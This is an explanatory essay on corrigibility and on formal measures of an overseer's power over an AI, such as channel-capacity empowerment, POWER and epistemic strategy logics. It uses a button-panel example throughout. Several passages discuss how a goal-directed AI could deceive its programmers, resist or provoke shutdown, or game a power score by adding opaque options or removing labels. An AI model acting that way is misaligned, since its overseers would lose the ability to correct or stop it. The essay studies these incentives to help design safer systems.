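# Measuring an Overseer's Power over AI: Ideal Principals, Bounded Principals and Corrigibility

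## Why corrigibility proposals measure the principal's power

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let its principal understand, correct, redirect and shut down the system, and to help the principal do so. The principal is the person or group whose instructions and corrections the AI is there to serve. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion because an agent that pursues a fixed goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run with the goal unchanged. By default, such an agent therefore has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or rewrite it, even if the programmers made a mistake in the goal and the agent is intelligent enough to realize it.

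Some corrigibility proposals have the AI preserve or increase its principal's power. The AI can do this only if it can tell more power from less, so it needs a power measure, which is a formula that scores how able a principal is to bring about whatever outcomes they might want.

A power measure applies once someone has decided who the principal should be, which is a separate and often contested question. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on one system, and treats the ranking of their interests as partly a governance choice.

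### From a list of behaviours to one aim

Soares and colleagues listed four properties of a corrigible system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, including when it builds new systems or modifies itself.

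Writing even the shutdown part of this list into an agent's goal is hard. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 4 points for obeying if someone presses the shutdown button, and the programmers will press it with probability one half. If the agent doesn't interfere, it expects 7 points. If it keeps the programmers away from the button through a deception that loses it 1 point, it gets 9, so it has an incentive to deceive them. Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 reverses the incentive, because the agent now expects 15 points if it doesn't interfere but can get 20 by doing something alarming enough to make the programmers press the button. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both results. In their simple model, the two incentives vanish if the reward for shutdown exactly equals what the agent could have earned by running, which makes it indifferent to the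 button.

An agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it when it breaks, even though repair was on the list. Indifference to one button also doesn't stop the agent from misleading people in other ways for the sake of its task.

Soares and colleagues reject another obvious remedy, which is to add a penalty for each forbidden act. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers but is penalized for "deception" has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would prefer a system that never runs this search, because running a search that would harm the programmers if it succeeded is a design error, even if success is unlikely.

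Some later researchers concluded that the list was the wrong starting point. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the overview of a sequence of essays, argues that one simple property generates obedience, caution, openness, low impact and willingness to accept shutdown. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Fallenstein also worked, had long thought of corrigibility as a loose collection of attractive properties. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes the single property an AI model's overriding objective, which is to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. Such a model would value self-preservation only as a way to preserve the principal's tool, and a shutdown command would override it immediately.

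Potham and Harms use examples to show how the old items are supposed to follow. In one, a principal tells the AI to draw pictures of cats. The pictures don't improve anyone's ability to correct the AI, but giving orders is one of the ways the principal corrects what the AI does, so ignoring even one order would take away some of that power. In another, the principal tells the AI to throw out all the food in the pantry, and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms class this as a failure of corrigibility, however kind the result, because the AI was optimizing for something other than the principal's power.

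In a later essay of the sequence, Harms gives the idea a sharper definition in English. A corrigible agent "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in the agent's design, thoughts and actions, including their consequences. It should do this particularly in ways that avoid creating problems the principal did not foresee. "Robustly" means that the behaviour should survive damage to the agent and mistakes in its construction. "Freely" excludes a principal whom the agent secretly controls, such as a person who can press any button she likes but acts on beliefs the AI chose for her.

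Harms regards manipulation as the hardest part of the subject. He starts with physical ways to block someone from acting on what she wants, such as handcuffing her, standing in her path or making so much noise that she cannot hear a colleague. A false belief can block her in the same way, and so can a true statement that the AI chose to distract her from something she would otherwise have thought about. He suggests from these cases that manipulation, as he uses the word, is simply disempowerment. Steering a person into a choice that is better for her than her own would have been still counts as manipulation, even if she likes the result, and empowering her includes leaving her able to choose badly.

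If he is right, a single score could replace several rules. An AI that maximized the principal's power would not need a separate rule against deceit, because deceit would lower the score.

Other researchers have proposed lists of objectives or narrower targets. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, requires only that an AI's goals allow changes that people request through designated channels. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) covers only shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule that an agent must not cause such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to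 stop it.

The single aim has a clear advantage over the listed behaviours because it applies to situations that nobody thought to list. It is also riskier, because it depends entirely on the score. Harms later added a note to his overview that his own attempt at a formula had "failed catastrophically". And the listed behaviours do not follow from every formula for power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) find that an AI maximizing their formula would mostly let people pause it but would usually disable a button that would destroy it. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at Harms's institute, has a more basic doubt. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he is sceptical that aiming at corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt.

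Measuring one principal's power also cannot settle how an AI should treat a bad principal, because a high score counts as just as good when the principal has terrible aims. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* separates a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, and says that designing a corrigible agent is an unsolved problem. Potham and Harms are in an awkward position here. Their training examples count it as a failure when an AI refuses its principal's order to write Holocaust denial, yet their section on governance asks for technical limits on some harmful actions whatever the principal commands.

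### The three parts of a power measure

A formula that scores a person's power needs a set of goals she might have, a model of how she would act on each of them, and a way of adding up the results. Heitzig and Potham state all three explicitly. Every other measure also includes all three, but leaves one or two implicit.

In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have got what she wanted, and every possible state must belong to at least one goal. The AI forms no belief about which goal she has. Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for this: human goals change, and no observer can identify them with certainty. Corrigibility provides a further reason, because a principal most needs to correct an AI when it is wrong about what she wants, so her power has to extend to goals the AI would not have guessed.

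Measured power depends a good deal on which set of goals is chosen. If sixteen shades of blue light count as sixteen goals, a person with a dimmer switch can appear to have a great deal of power. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and the level of detail could produce convenient but inaccurate models. Considering many hypothetical goals also means that manipulation does not always count as disempowerment. An AI might talk a person out of wanting something while leaving her perfectly able to get it if she did want it. Her chances of achieving each goal would be unchanged, so a score based only on those chances would not change either.

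A measure of power also has to combine the results for different goals into one number, and reasonable ways of doing this can disagree. Suppose a person has two possible goals. In the first situation, she is certain to reach one and can never reach the other. In the second, she has a 50% chance of reaching each. Her average chance is 50% in both situations, so they tie. Counting the goals she is certain to reach ranks the first situation higher, by one to zero. Counting the goals she has any chance of reaching ranks the second higher, by two to one.

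The measures differ most in the remaining component, the model of how the principal acts. A goal-conditioned policy specifies how a person would act in each situation for each goal she might have. Suppose a hotel guest faces two unmarked taps. She turns the left tap nine times in ten if she wants hot water, and the right tap nine times in ten if she wants cold. With ordinary plumbing, with hot water on the left, her attainment probability, the chance that she reaches her goal, is 90% for either goal. If the plumber crossed the pipes and she doesn't know it, that probability falls to 10%. Her options are the same in both bathrooms, so an idealized measure, which assumes the principal makes the best possible use of every option, gives them equal scores. A bounded measure, which uses a model of what she knows or would do, can give them different scores.

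Several measures replace attainment with mutual information, which is the amount that learning one thing tells an observer, on average, about another. The unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Written out for a person's action A and the resulting state S, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state beforehand and H(S | A) is the average uncertainty left once the observer knows the action. If the guest turns each tap equally often and each tap always gives its own temperature, the tap carries one bit about the water. If both taps run lukewarm it carries none. If each tap gives its usual temperature only nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits.

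Crossing the pipes does not change this figure. The tap still determines the temperature, so the action still carries one bit of information about it, even though the guest now mostly gets the temperature she did not want. Mutual information between action and result measures how much her actions affect the result, but not whether she gets the result she wanted. Channel-capacity empowerment, the measure introduced by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, is the maximum of this mutual information over all probability distributions over actions.

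The most common way to model an imperfect chooser is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability that she picks an option is proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's value to her and β sets how reliably she chooses. If one option is worth 1 and the other 0, she picks the better one half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% with β = 3. The number of options matters too. With β still at 3, if one option is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, she picks the best one only about 69% of the time, because she has a small chance of picking each of the others. Heitzig and Potham use this model to work out how many options an AI should offer a person.

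The Boltzmann model captures slips better than it captures ignorance. If v is the true value of each option, a Boltzmann-rational guest never does worse than chance, however small β is, so the model cannot represent the guest with crossed pipes who is wrong nine times in ten. To represent her, the modeller has to set v to the value she believes each option has, which requires knowing what she believes.

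### The panel example

The measures can be compared using a single example. A principal controls an AI through a panel of buttons. There are sixteen possible outcomes, and each is equally likely to be her goal. At first the panel has six buttons, each producing a different outcome, and she understands all six, meaning she knows which outcome each produces. She presses the button that produces her goal if there is one, and otherwise presses one of the six at random.

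The AI then replaces the panel with a new one that has sixteen buttons, one for each outcome. She recognizes the buttons for four of the six outcomes she could bring about before, and if her goal is one of those four, she presses the right button. For any other goal, she presses one of the twelve unfamiliar buttons at random, because she doesn't know which of them is right.

| | Old panel | New panel |
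|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 6 | 16 |
| Outcomes with a button | 6 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Buttons she understands | 6 | 4 |
| If no button she understands serves her goal | Presses one of the 6 at random | Presses one of the 12 unfamiliar buttons at random |

It isn't clear that she has gained power. The new panel has buttons for ten outcomes that no button could produce before, and someone who knew the panel could bring about any outcome on the list. But she has to guess which button produces which outcome, even for the two she could reliably produce before. She may think this a good trade if she has time to learn the buttons, but it looks much worse if she has to act today.

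The AI has told no lies and has taken no outcome away. But one of the two outcomes she no longer recognizes could be the AI's own shutdown. The fourth item on the 2015 list requires the AI to preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down. The stop button would still be on the panel and still work, but she couldn't tell it from the eleven others. If we measure her power by assuming she always finds the right button, she has lost none of her power to stop the AI.

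## Measures that assume a perfect principal

Three power measures in the AI safety literature assume, in effect, a principal who always finds the best way to act. The assumption comes from a maximization in each formula, which takes the highest score over all the ways the principal might act.

### Channel-capacity empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced their measure in 2005 to describe organisms and robots, and researchers only later applied it to the people an AI serves. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain the motivation using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. The measure quantifies this preparedness without specifying a task.

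Suppose an agent in state s takes T actions in a row and the world ends up in state S_T. The agent's empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a₁, …, a_T) of I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T | s),

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of actions and I is mutual information. "Capacity" is the engineer's word for the most information a noisy line can carry. Here the line runs from the agent's actions to the later state of the world.

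*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) distinguishes the distribution that achieves the capacity from the one that governs what an agent actually does. The agent doesn't have to follow the capacity-achieving distribution, so the score measures what the agent could do to the world, whether or not it ever does it.

Suppose the AI adds a seventh button to the old panel, and it does the same thing as the sixth. Someone who pressed all seven equally often would send 2.52 bits, slightly less than before, because one outcome now comes up twice as often as the others. The maximizing distribution splits the sixth button's share between the two duplicates, which brings the information sent back to 2.58 bits. Duplicate buttons therefore don't change the capacity. When each button's outcome is certain, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable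 states the buttons can produce.

For the panel example, that gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits for the old panel and log₂ 16 = 4 bits for the new one. To reach 4 bits, the principal must press all sixteen buttons equally often, which no principal with a goal in mind would do. The formula also doesn't account for whether she knows what any button does.

Salge and colleagues require that the agent can sense its effects, so an influence it cannot perceive adds nothing to the measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a more recent paper, makes this explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. Neither refinement helps with the new panel, because the principal can see which outcome she got but could not have predicted it.

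Channel capacity also has a fault that doesn't depend on the principal's skill. Its formula contains no goals, so control over things nobody cares about counts in full. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that must choose between two ways of helping a person. She has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give her a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, while blocking the goals themselves. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so she has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories and a capacity of 9 bits. Or the robot can freeze the switches and let her reach any of the four goals. She can then reach one goal at one of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories and a capacity of about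 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized capacity would give her the switches, and she would reach none of her goals.

### POWER: average optimal value

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) include goals in their formula for power, which they write POWER. They wanted to know whether an AI would tend to acquire power whatever its objective, so they originally used the formula to score the AI's own position. A corrigibility proposal can apply the same formula to the principal.

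A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state of the world. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. For a given R, the optimal value V*_R(s) is the largest total reward that any policy can expect to collect starting from s, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

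where E_R is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The maximization sits inside V*_R, and the formula carries it out separately for each reward function. A principal who wants outcome nine gets the best policy for outcome nine, and one who wants outcome ten gets the best policy for that.

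To score the panel, we assume that each of the sixteen goals assigns a reward of 1 to its own outcome and 0 to everything else, and that an outcome lasts once it occurs. POWER is then the probability that an optimal principal attains her goal, averaged over the sixteen goals. It is 6/16 on the old panel, where she can reach six of them, and 1 on the new panel, where she can reach them all.

The size of the gain depends on the chosen distribution of goals. If each outcome has an independent reward drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the best of six draws averages 6/7, or about 0.86, and the best of sixteen averages 16/17, or about 0.94. Most of the gain disappears because a principal with these milder preferences could usually find something she liked among the original six. But no distribution makes the new panel score lower, because it offers every outcome the old one did and adding outcomes never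 makes the best one worse. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for situations where neither set of options contains the other. If one situation offers a copy of everything available in the other, with different states playing the same roles, it has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways of reassigning rewards among states, ties aside.

They also argue that POWER handles time better than channel capacity does. Capacity needs a fixed number of steps T, and in one of their environments it alternates depending on whether T is even or odd, so it never converges as T grows. They also describe two situations that have equal capacity at every T, even though the agent can choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently in only one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this second problem by measuring information about the whole course of events, not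 just its end. Their version also lets each action respond to what has happened so far, whereas the original fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance.

### Policy-modification corrigibility

A principal might have great influence over the world and none over the AI. Alexander Turner, lead author of the POWER paper, proposed a score for influence over the AI itself in a 2021 post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. Let π_H(t) be the policy the human follows now, and π_AI(n) the policy the AI follows at some later time n. The score is

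max over p of I(π_H(t); π_AI(n) | s_t, π_AI(t)),

where p is a probability distribution over human policies and the bar means that the present state and the AI's present policy are known. It is channel capacity again, with the human's way of acting at one end of the line and the AI's future rule of conduct at the other. An AI that jumps left whenever the human jumps left scores nothing for it, because its policy stays the same throughout. It scores well if different human policies would leave it with different policies of its own.

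In Turner's toy example, a human and an AI are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI at a terminal. The AI gets the minimum score if it immediately disables the terminal or always forces a colour. Manipulation that overrides her choice some of the time also lowers the score, but persuasion doesn't, on the assumption that she could ignore it if she tried.

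If the sixteen outcomes on the panel are sixteen replacement policies for the AI, and the human can press any button, the score rises from 2.58 to 4 bits, just as channel capacity does. Turner restricts the maximum to policies "cognitively accessible to the human", which partly allows for her limits, but within that set the formula still uses whichever distribution carries the most information. It is also unclear what the restriction excludes here, since anyone can think of pressing the ninth button without knowing what it installs.

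The post itself gives two ways the score can go wrong. An AI could install the opposite of every policy the human asks for without lowering the score, just as crossing the hotel guest's pipes left the information unchanged. It could also kill her immediately before adopting the policy she had communicated and still count as highly corrigible. Readers added others in the comments. One reader, tailcalled, objected in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* that the maximum can depend on human policies that no human would follow. An AI that accepted any instruction, but only if the human first entered a torture chamber to give it, could score very well. Another reader imagined a world with 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the good policies is worth about 100 bits and one among the bad policies about 166, so the AI would score higher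 by offering only the bad ones.

Turner replied that he was describing one aspect of corrigibility, not proposing a solution. In the post, he had already called the score "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against."

### The case for assuming a perfect principal

These measures have advantages over ones that model a fallible person. Most obviously, channel capacity and POWER need no psychology. To compute either, the AI needs to know what each action would lead to, and for POWER it also needs a set of goals. It doesn't need to know how a tired operator reads a warning light or how a committee will vote. Salge and colleagues also see it as an advantage of channel capacity that the same formula applies to a bacterium in a sugar solution, a chimpanzee in a social group and a person with a bank account.

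An idealized score is also an upper bound, because no principal, however well trained or well advised, can exceed the optimal principal's average. Capacity is a similar bound. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a person's pursuit of her goals can never reveal more information about those goals than the capacity allows. A low score is therefore more trustworthy than a high one, since a real principal may fall well short of the bound. If the AI cuts the wire behind the stop button, even an optimal principal can no longer stop it, so the score falls whatever we assume about her habits. A rule that the AI must not let the score fall therefore catches real losses of options, even if the score is a poor thing to maximize.

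Assuming a perfect principal can also give partial protection against tampering. An AI that evaluates itself on a bounded measure may score higher by adopting a description that overstates the principal's abilities than by helping her. Channel capacity and POWER contain no such description to alter, but policy-modification corrigibility has one in its set of accessible policies. Even without such a description, the AI could still adopt a model of the world that inflates its score.

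Idealizing the principal also avoids limiting the measure to what people can do today. If an AI gives a piano to someone who can't yet play, a measure based on her present skill would give the AI no credit until she learned.

### A test with assistants that do not know the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on simulated and real people in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"). They trained an assistant on its ordinary reward plus a bonus for the human's empowerment. The assistant never saw the human's goal. Most earlier assistants had tried to infer the goal from the person's actions, which goes wrong when the true goal is not among the candidates or there are too many candidates.

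In their first experiment, a simulated human on a grid headed straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy to move stood in the way. The assistant could move the blocks. It estimated the human's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end positions. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a failure if the human had not arrived after 1,000 steps. These are the results with the human boxed in at the centre of the grid:

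| Assistant | Success | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The assistants that inferred the goal failed when an assistant mistakenly put a block on the true goal. The human then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress again. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but took nearly twice as long as an assistant with a short, correct list of goals.

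The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people practiced alone for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each of two automated copilots. Neither copilot received the location of the landing site. Players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained on the bonus. They agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions asked.

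In the study with real people, Du and colleagues used the spread of the lander's final positions across ten random continuations instead of channel capacity, which was too slow to compute during play. The result therefore supports the general idea of keeping a system controllable more than it supports the channel capacity formula.

The bonus also had to be small, because with a larger weight on it the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A steady craft in the air can reach more places than a landed one, so the copilot kept the player's options open by preventing her from landing, which was what she wanted to do.

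Du and colleagues suggested combining empowerment with goal inference as the next step. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adapts channel capacity to several agents who affect one another, a case the original formula does not cover directly. Heitzig and Potham replaced channel capacity with a measure based on attainment probabilities, partly because capacity does not account for human error.

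### What the AI would be rewarded for

Suppose the AI can build either a panel of fifteen buttons, each clearly labelled with its outcome, or a panel of sixteen unlabelled buttons. The labelled panel has a capacity of 3.91 bits and the unlabelled one 4 bits. An optimal principal reaches her goal with probability 15/16 on the labelled panel and with certainty on the unlabelled one. An AI that maximized either score would therefore build the unlabelled panel. But a principal who can tell the buttons apart only by reading their labels would reach her goal with probability 15/16 on the labelled panel and 1/16 on the unlabelled one.

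The perverse incentive most characteristic of idealized measures is to add outcomes. Each one raises the score by the same amount whether or not anyone can work out how to bring it about, so an AI that can add outcomes will keep doing so. Heitzig and Potham draw the same conclusion about a robot that maximizes channel capacity, which would offer people as many options as it could.

The AI also gets no credit for explaining anything. If it labelled the twelve unfamiliar buttons on the new panel, the scores would stay at 4 bits and 1, because they already assume a user who needs no labels. The AI would not write labels if it could spend the time or effort on adding a seventeenth outcome instead. It would also lose nothing by removing the labels that were already there.

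Asking for confirmation looks even worse. An optimal principal never presses a button by accident, so a message asking whether she is sure can only delay her. With a discount factor of 0.99, one extra step cuts the value of reaching her goal by 1%. A real principal who hits the wrong button one time in ten might gladly accept that delay, particularly if the button does something irreversible, but the formula leaves out her mistakes. Heitzig and Potham add that a robot maximizing capacity would have no reason to make binding commitments about how it will respond to her. Such commitments help people who have to guess what the robot will do, and the formula assumes that the principal doesn't have to guess.

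Du and colleagues' gridworld could not have revealed these incentives. The simulated human knew what every available move would do, so it never had an option it didn't understand.

### Optimal given what?

"The best policy" can mean two things when the principal doesn't know everything. It can be the policy that works best given how the world really is, or the one that works best given only what she has observed. Take a goal that lies behind one of the twelve unfamiliar buttons. Let b be a button and w the wiring, meaning which button produces which outcome, and suppose that every arrangement of those twelve is equally likely as far as she can tell. Her best chance on one press is

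given the true wiring: E_w[max over b of P(b produces her goal | w)] = 1,

given what she observes: max over b of E_w[P(b produces her goal | w)] = 1/12.

The two lines differ only in the order of averaging and maximizing. The upper line maximizes separately for each wiring, so the choice of button can depend on the wiring, whereas the lower line uses the same button for every wiring.

Turner and colleagues work with fully observable environments and leave partial observation to later research, so POWER as they define it assumes an agent that sees the state of the environment before choosing an action. They point out that this can be odd, because there is a policy under which a person buys the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that she has the power to win the lottery. Salge and colleagues likewise distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of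 it, which depends on how good its model of the world is, and they mostly compute empowerment from the objective state of the world.

For the panel example, the choice decides whether the principal has gained or lost:

| | Old panel | New panel, given the true wiring | New panel, given what she observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2.58 bits | 4 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Average attainment probability of an optimal principal | 6/16 | 16/16 | 5/16 |

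The figures in the last column assume one press. To her, the twelve unfamiliar buttons are all the same gamble, so she has five distinguishable options, four with a known result and one with a random result, and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32. Her average chance of achieving a goal is 5/16 because she is sure of four of the sixteen goals and has a one-in-twelve chance at each of the others.

The answer also depends on how many presses she has. If she can undo a wrong press and try another button, her average chance after k presses is (4 + k)/16, for k up to twelve. The new panel is worse than the old one if she has a single press, equal if she has two and better if she has three or more. The extra presses help someone choosing a colour scheme, but they do not help someone looking for the stop button if one of the wrong buttons does something she cannot undo.

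Scoring the principal on what she observes removes some of the perverse incentives. Labelling the twelve buttons would now raise her score from 5/16 to 16/16. But the measure still assumes she is perfect in every other respect. She never acts by mistake, so the AI still has no reason to ask whether she meant what she did. She also works out everything that follows from what she observes. If the AI handed her a thousand-page wiring diagram, her score would rise to the maximum at once, even if she had only a minute to act.

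## Counting only the strategies a principal knows how to use

A score based on what the principal observes still counts goals she would reach only by a lucky guess among the unfamiliar buttons. A stricter measure counts a goal only if she knows how to reach it. Logicians who study what agents can achieve have defined in detail what this requires. They developed their definitions to specify and check systems in which several people or programs interact, such as ticket machines and elections, so using them to score an AI's principal is an adaptation.

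### The robber and the safe

In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes describe a robber standing in a bank vault in front of a safe. The banker has set the code to 23087 and gone to lunch. If the robber types the right code, the safe opens. If he types a wrong one, the vault door closes and traps him.

Typing 23087 would open the safe, so an action that opens it exists. The robber knows that such an action exists, because he knows that some code works. But he doesn't know which action it is, and Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that he therefore lacks the ability to open the safe for sure. A robber who suspected that the banker had welded the safe shut wouldn't know that any action would open it, let alone which one.

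Philosophers of language call the second kind of knowledge *de dicto* and the third *de re*. The robber knows *that* some code opens the safe, but he doesn't know *of* any particular code that it opens the safe. He has the ability to open it in a causal sense but not in an epistemic one, to use the terms of *Ability and knowledge*, a more recent article on the same distinction.

*Using Multiple Models of Reality* (Jamroga, 2004) describes a card game in which the player always meets the second condition and never the third. The deck has an Ace, a King and a Queen. The Ace beats the King, the King beats the Queen and the Queen beats the Ace. The player and her opponent get one card each, and she may keep hers or trade it for the card left over. If she holds the Ace, keeping it wins against the King and trading it wins against the Queen. The other two cards work the same way. In every deal,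 one of her two moves wins, and she knows this, but she can only guess which. Under a measure that counts the winning moves that exist, she can win every time.

### Strategies that an agent could carry out

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is the standard logic for questions of this kind. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the group A has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. A strategy assigns an action to every state of the world, and ATL assumes that agents can see which state they are in.

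An early extension of ATL added knowledge to the logic but kept this notion of a strategy. As a result, the robber has a strategy in that logic for robbing the bank even before the banker chooses a code. He types 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. He can't carry this out, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

Later versions allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart:

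if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′),

where s(q) is the action in state q and ~ means that the agent can't distinguish the two states.

Requiring strategies to be uniform rules out the robber's long list, but not "type 23087", which prescribes the same action whatever he sees. So the robber gains a uniform strategy that is certain to open the safe as soon as the banker sets the code, even though he has learned nothing. If we measured a principal's power this way, an AI could raise the measurement by fixing a hidden setting that she had no means of discovering.

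Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004), in *Agents that Know How to Play*, therefore add a further requirement, that the agent can identify the winning strategy. In his thesis, which includes this research, Jamroga writes the three conditions as formulas. Let F be a uniform strategy, let [F]φ mean that carrying out F guarantees φ, and let K mean "she knows that". Then

a winning strategy exists: ∃F [F]φ,

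she knows that one exists: K ∃F [F]φ,

she knows which one it is: ∃F K [F]φ.

In these logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every state she can't distinguish from the actual one. The second formula lets the winning strategy differ between those states, while the third requires a single strategy that wins in all of them. The robber's safe has 100,000 possible codes. For each code, some action opens the safe, but no single action works for all of them.

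If the principal is a group, the third condition has several versions. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out that the members might find the strategy by pooling what they know, one member might find it and tell the rest, or they might hire a consulting firm to find it. The AI could be the consultant, but then the group's power would depend on the AI's advice. Even full shared knowledge may not be enough. In another of Jamroga's examples, two people each show heads or tails and win if they match. Both know this, and each knows that the other knows, but they still lose if one picks heads and the other picks tails.

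### The panel under the three conditions

For a single press, the panel example gives these counts, with the base-2 logarithm of each for comparison with channel capacity:

| Condition for counting a goal | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| A button for it exists | 6 (2.58 bits) | 16 (4 bits) |
| She knows that a button for it exists | 6 (2.58 bits) | 16 (4 bits) |
| She knows which button it is | 6 (2.58 bits) | 4 (2 bits) |

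The second row assumes that someone has told her that every outcome has a button. If nobody has told her this, the entry for the new panel is also 4.

By the third condition, the AI has reduced her power by a third. Her average chance of success falls less steeply, from 6/16 to 5/16, because, unlike the count, it includes lucky guesses.

If she can undo a wrong press and try again, her average chance rises steadily with each press. But the number of goals she is certain to reach stays at 4 through eleven presses, then jumps to 16 at the twelfth, when she has had time to try every unfamiliar button.

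These logics handle ignorance better than error. They assume that if a principal can't tell situation A from situation B, she can't tell B from A either. For example, the hotel guest's plumber may have crossed the pipes. If she can't tell a crossed bathroom from an ordinary one, she doesn't know which tap gives hot water in either, so she scores zero in both. If she can tell them apart, she isn't fooled. Neither case covers a guest who is sure, wrongly, that hot water is on the left.

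### Strategies short enough to follow

The third formula requires the principal to know which strategy works, but it still allows for a principal with unlimited reasoning ability, who would understand the thousand-page wiring diagram immediately.

*Natural Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, addresses part of this problem by observing that people are bad at carrying out complicated plans and unlikely to think of them. In ATL, a customer counts as able to get a ticket from a machine even if her simplest successful strategy has millions of clauses. The paper replaces ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≤k)φ, which is true only if the group has a winning strategy of size k or less. It suggests that a ticket machine should offer the customer a strategy of size at most 10. To prevent vote selling, it might be enough that the voter and buyer have no strategy of size 50 or less, because most voters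 couldn't follow a longer one.

A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so there is always something to do. The size of the strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions, leaving out parentheses:

size(s) = Σ |φ|, summed over all rules (φ, α) in s,

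where φ is the condition, α the action and |φ| the number of symbols in φ.

*Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) extends the definition to agents who can't see everything. It requires the conditions in a strategy to be about what the agent knows. In the paper's example, two robots collect parts from a machine with two output belts, and a part that arrives at an unattended belt falls and breaks. Both robots start at the first belt. The first robot can't see the second. The second can see whether they are together, but not which belt it is at. The first robot's strategy is to stay put, which takes one symbol, the condition that is always true. The second robot's strategy is "if you know that you are not both in the starting position, stay; otherwise move". This takes four symbols, one each for "know", "not", "starting position" and "otherwise".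 The two strategies together have size 5, and no plan of size 4 protects the parts.

"Press the ninth button" is a strategy of size 1, because its only condition is the one that is always true. Every outcome on the new panel therefore has a strategy of size 1, and the count is back to 16. By default, natural ability requires only that a short working strategy exists, not that the agent can identify it. Jamroga and colleagues note that a simple change to the definition adds the second requirement, which brings the count down to 4 again. A principal needs to be able to follow a strategy and to know that it is the right one.

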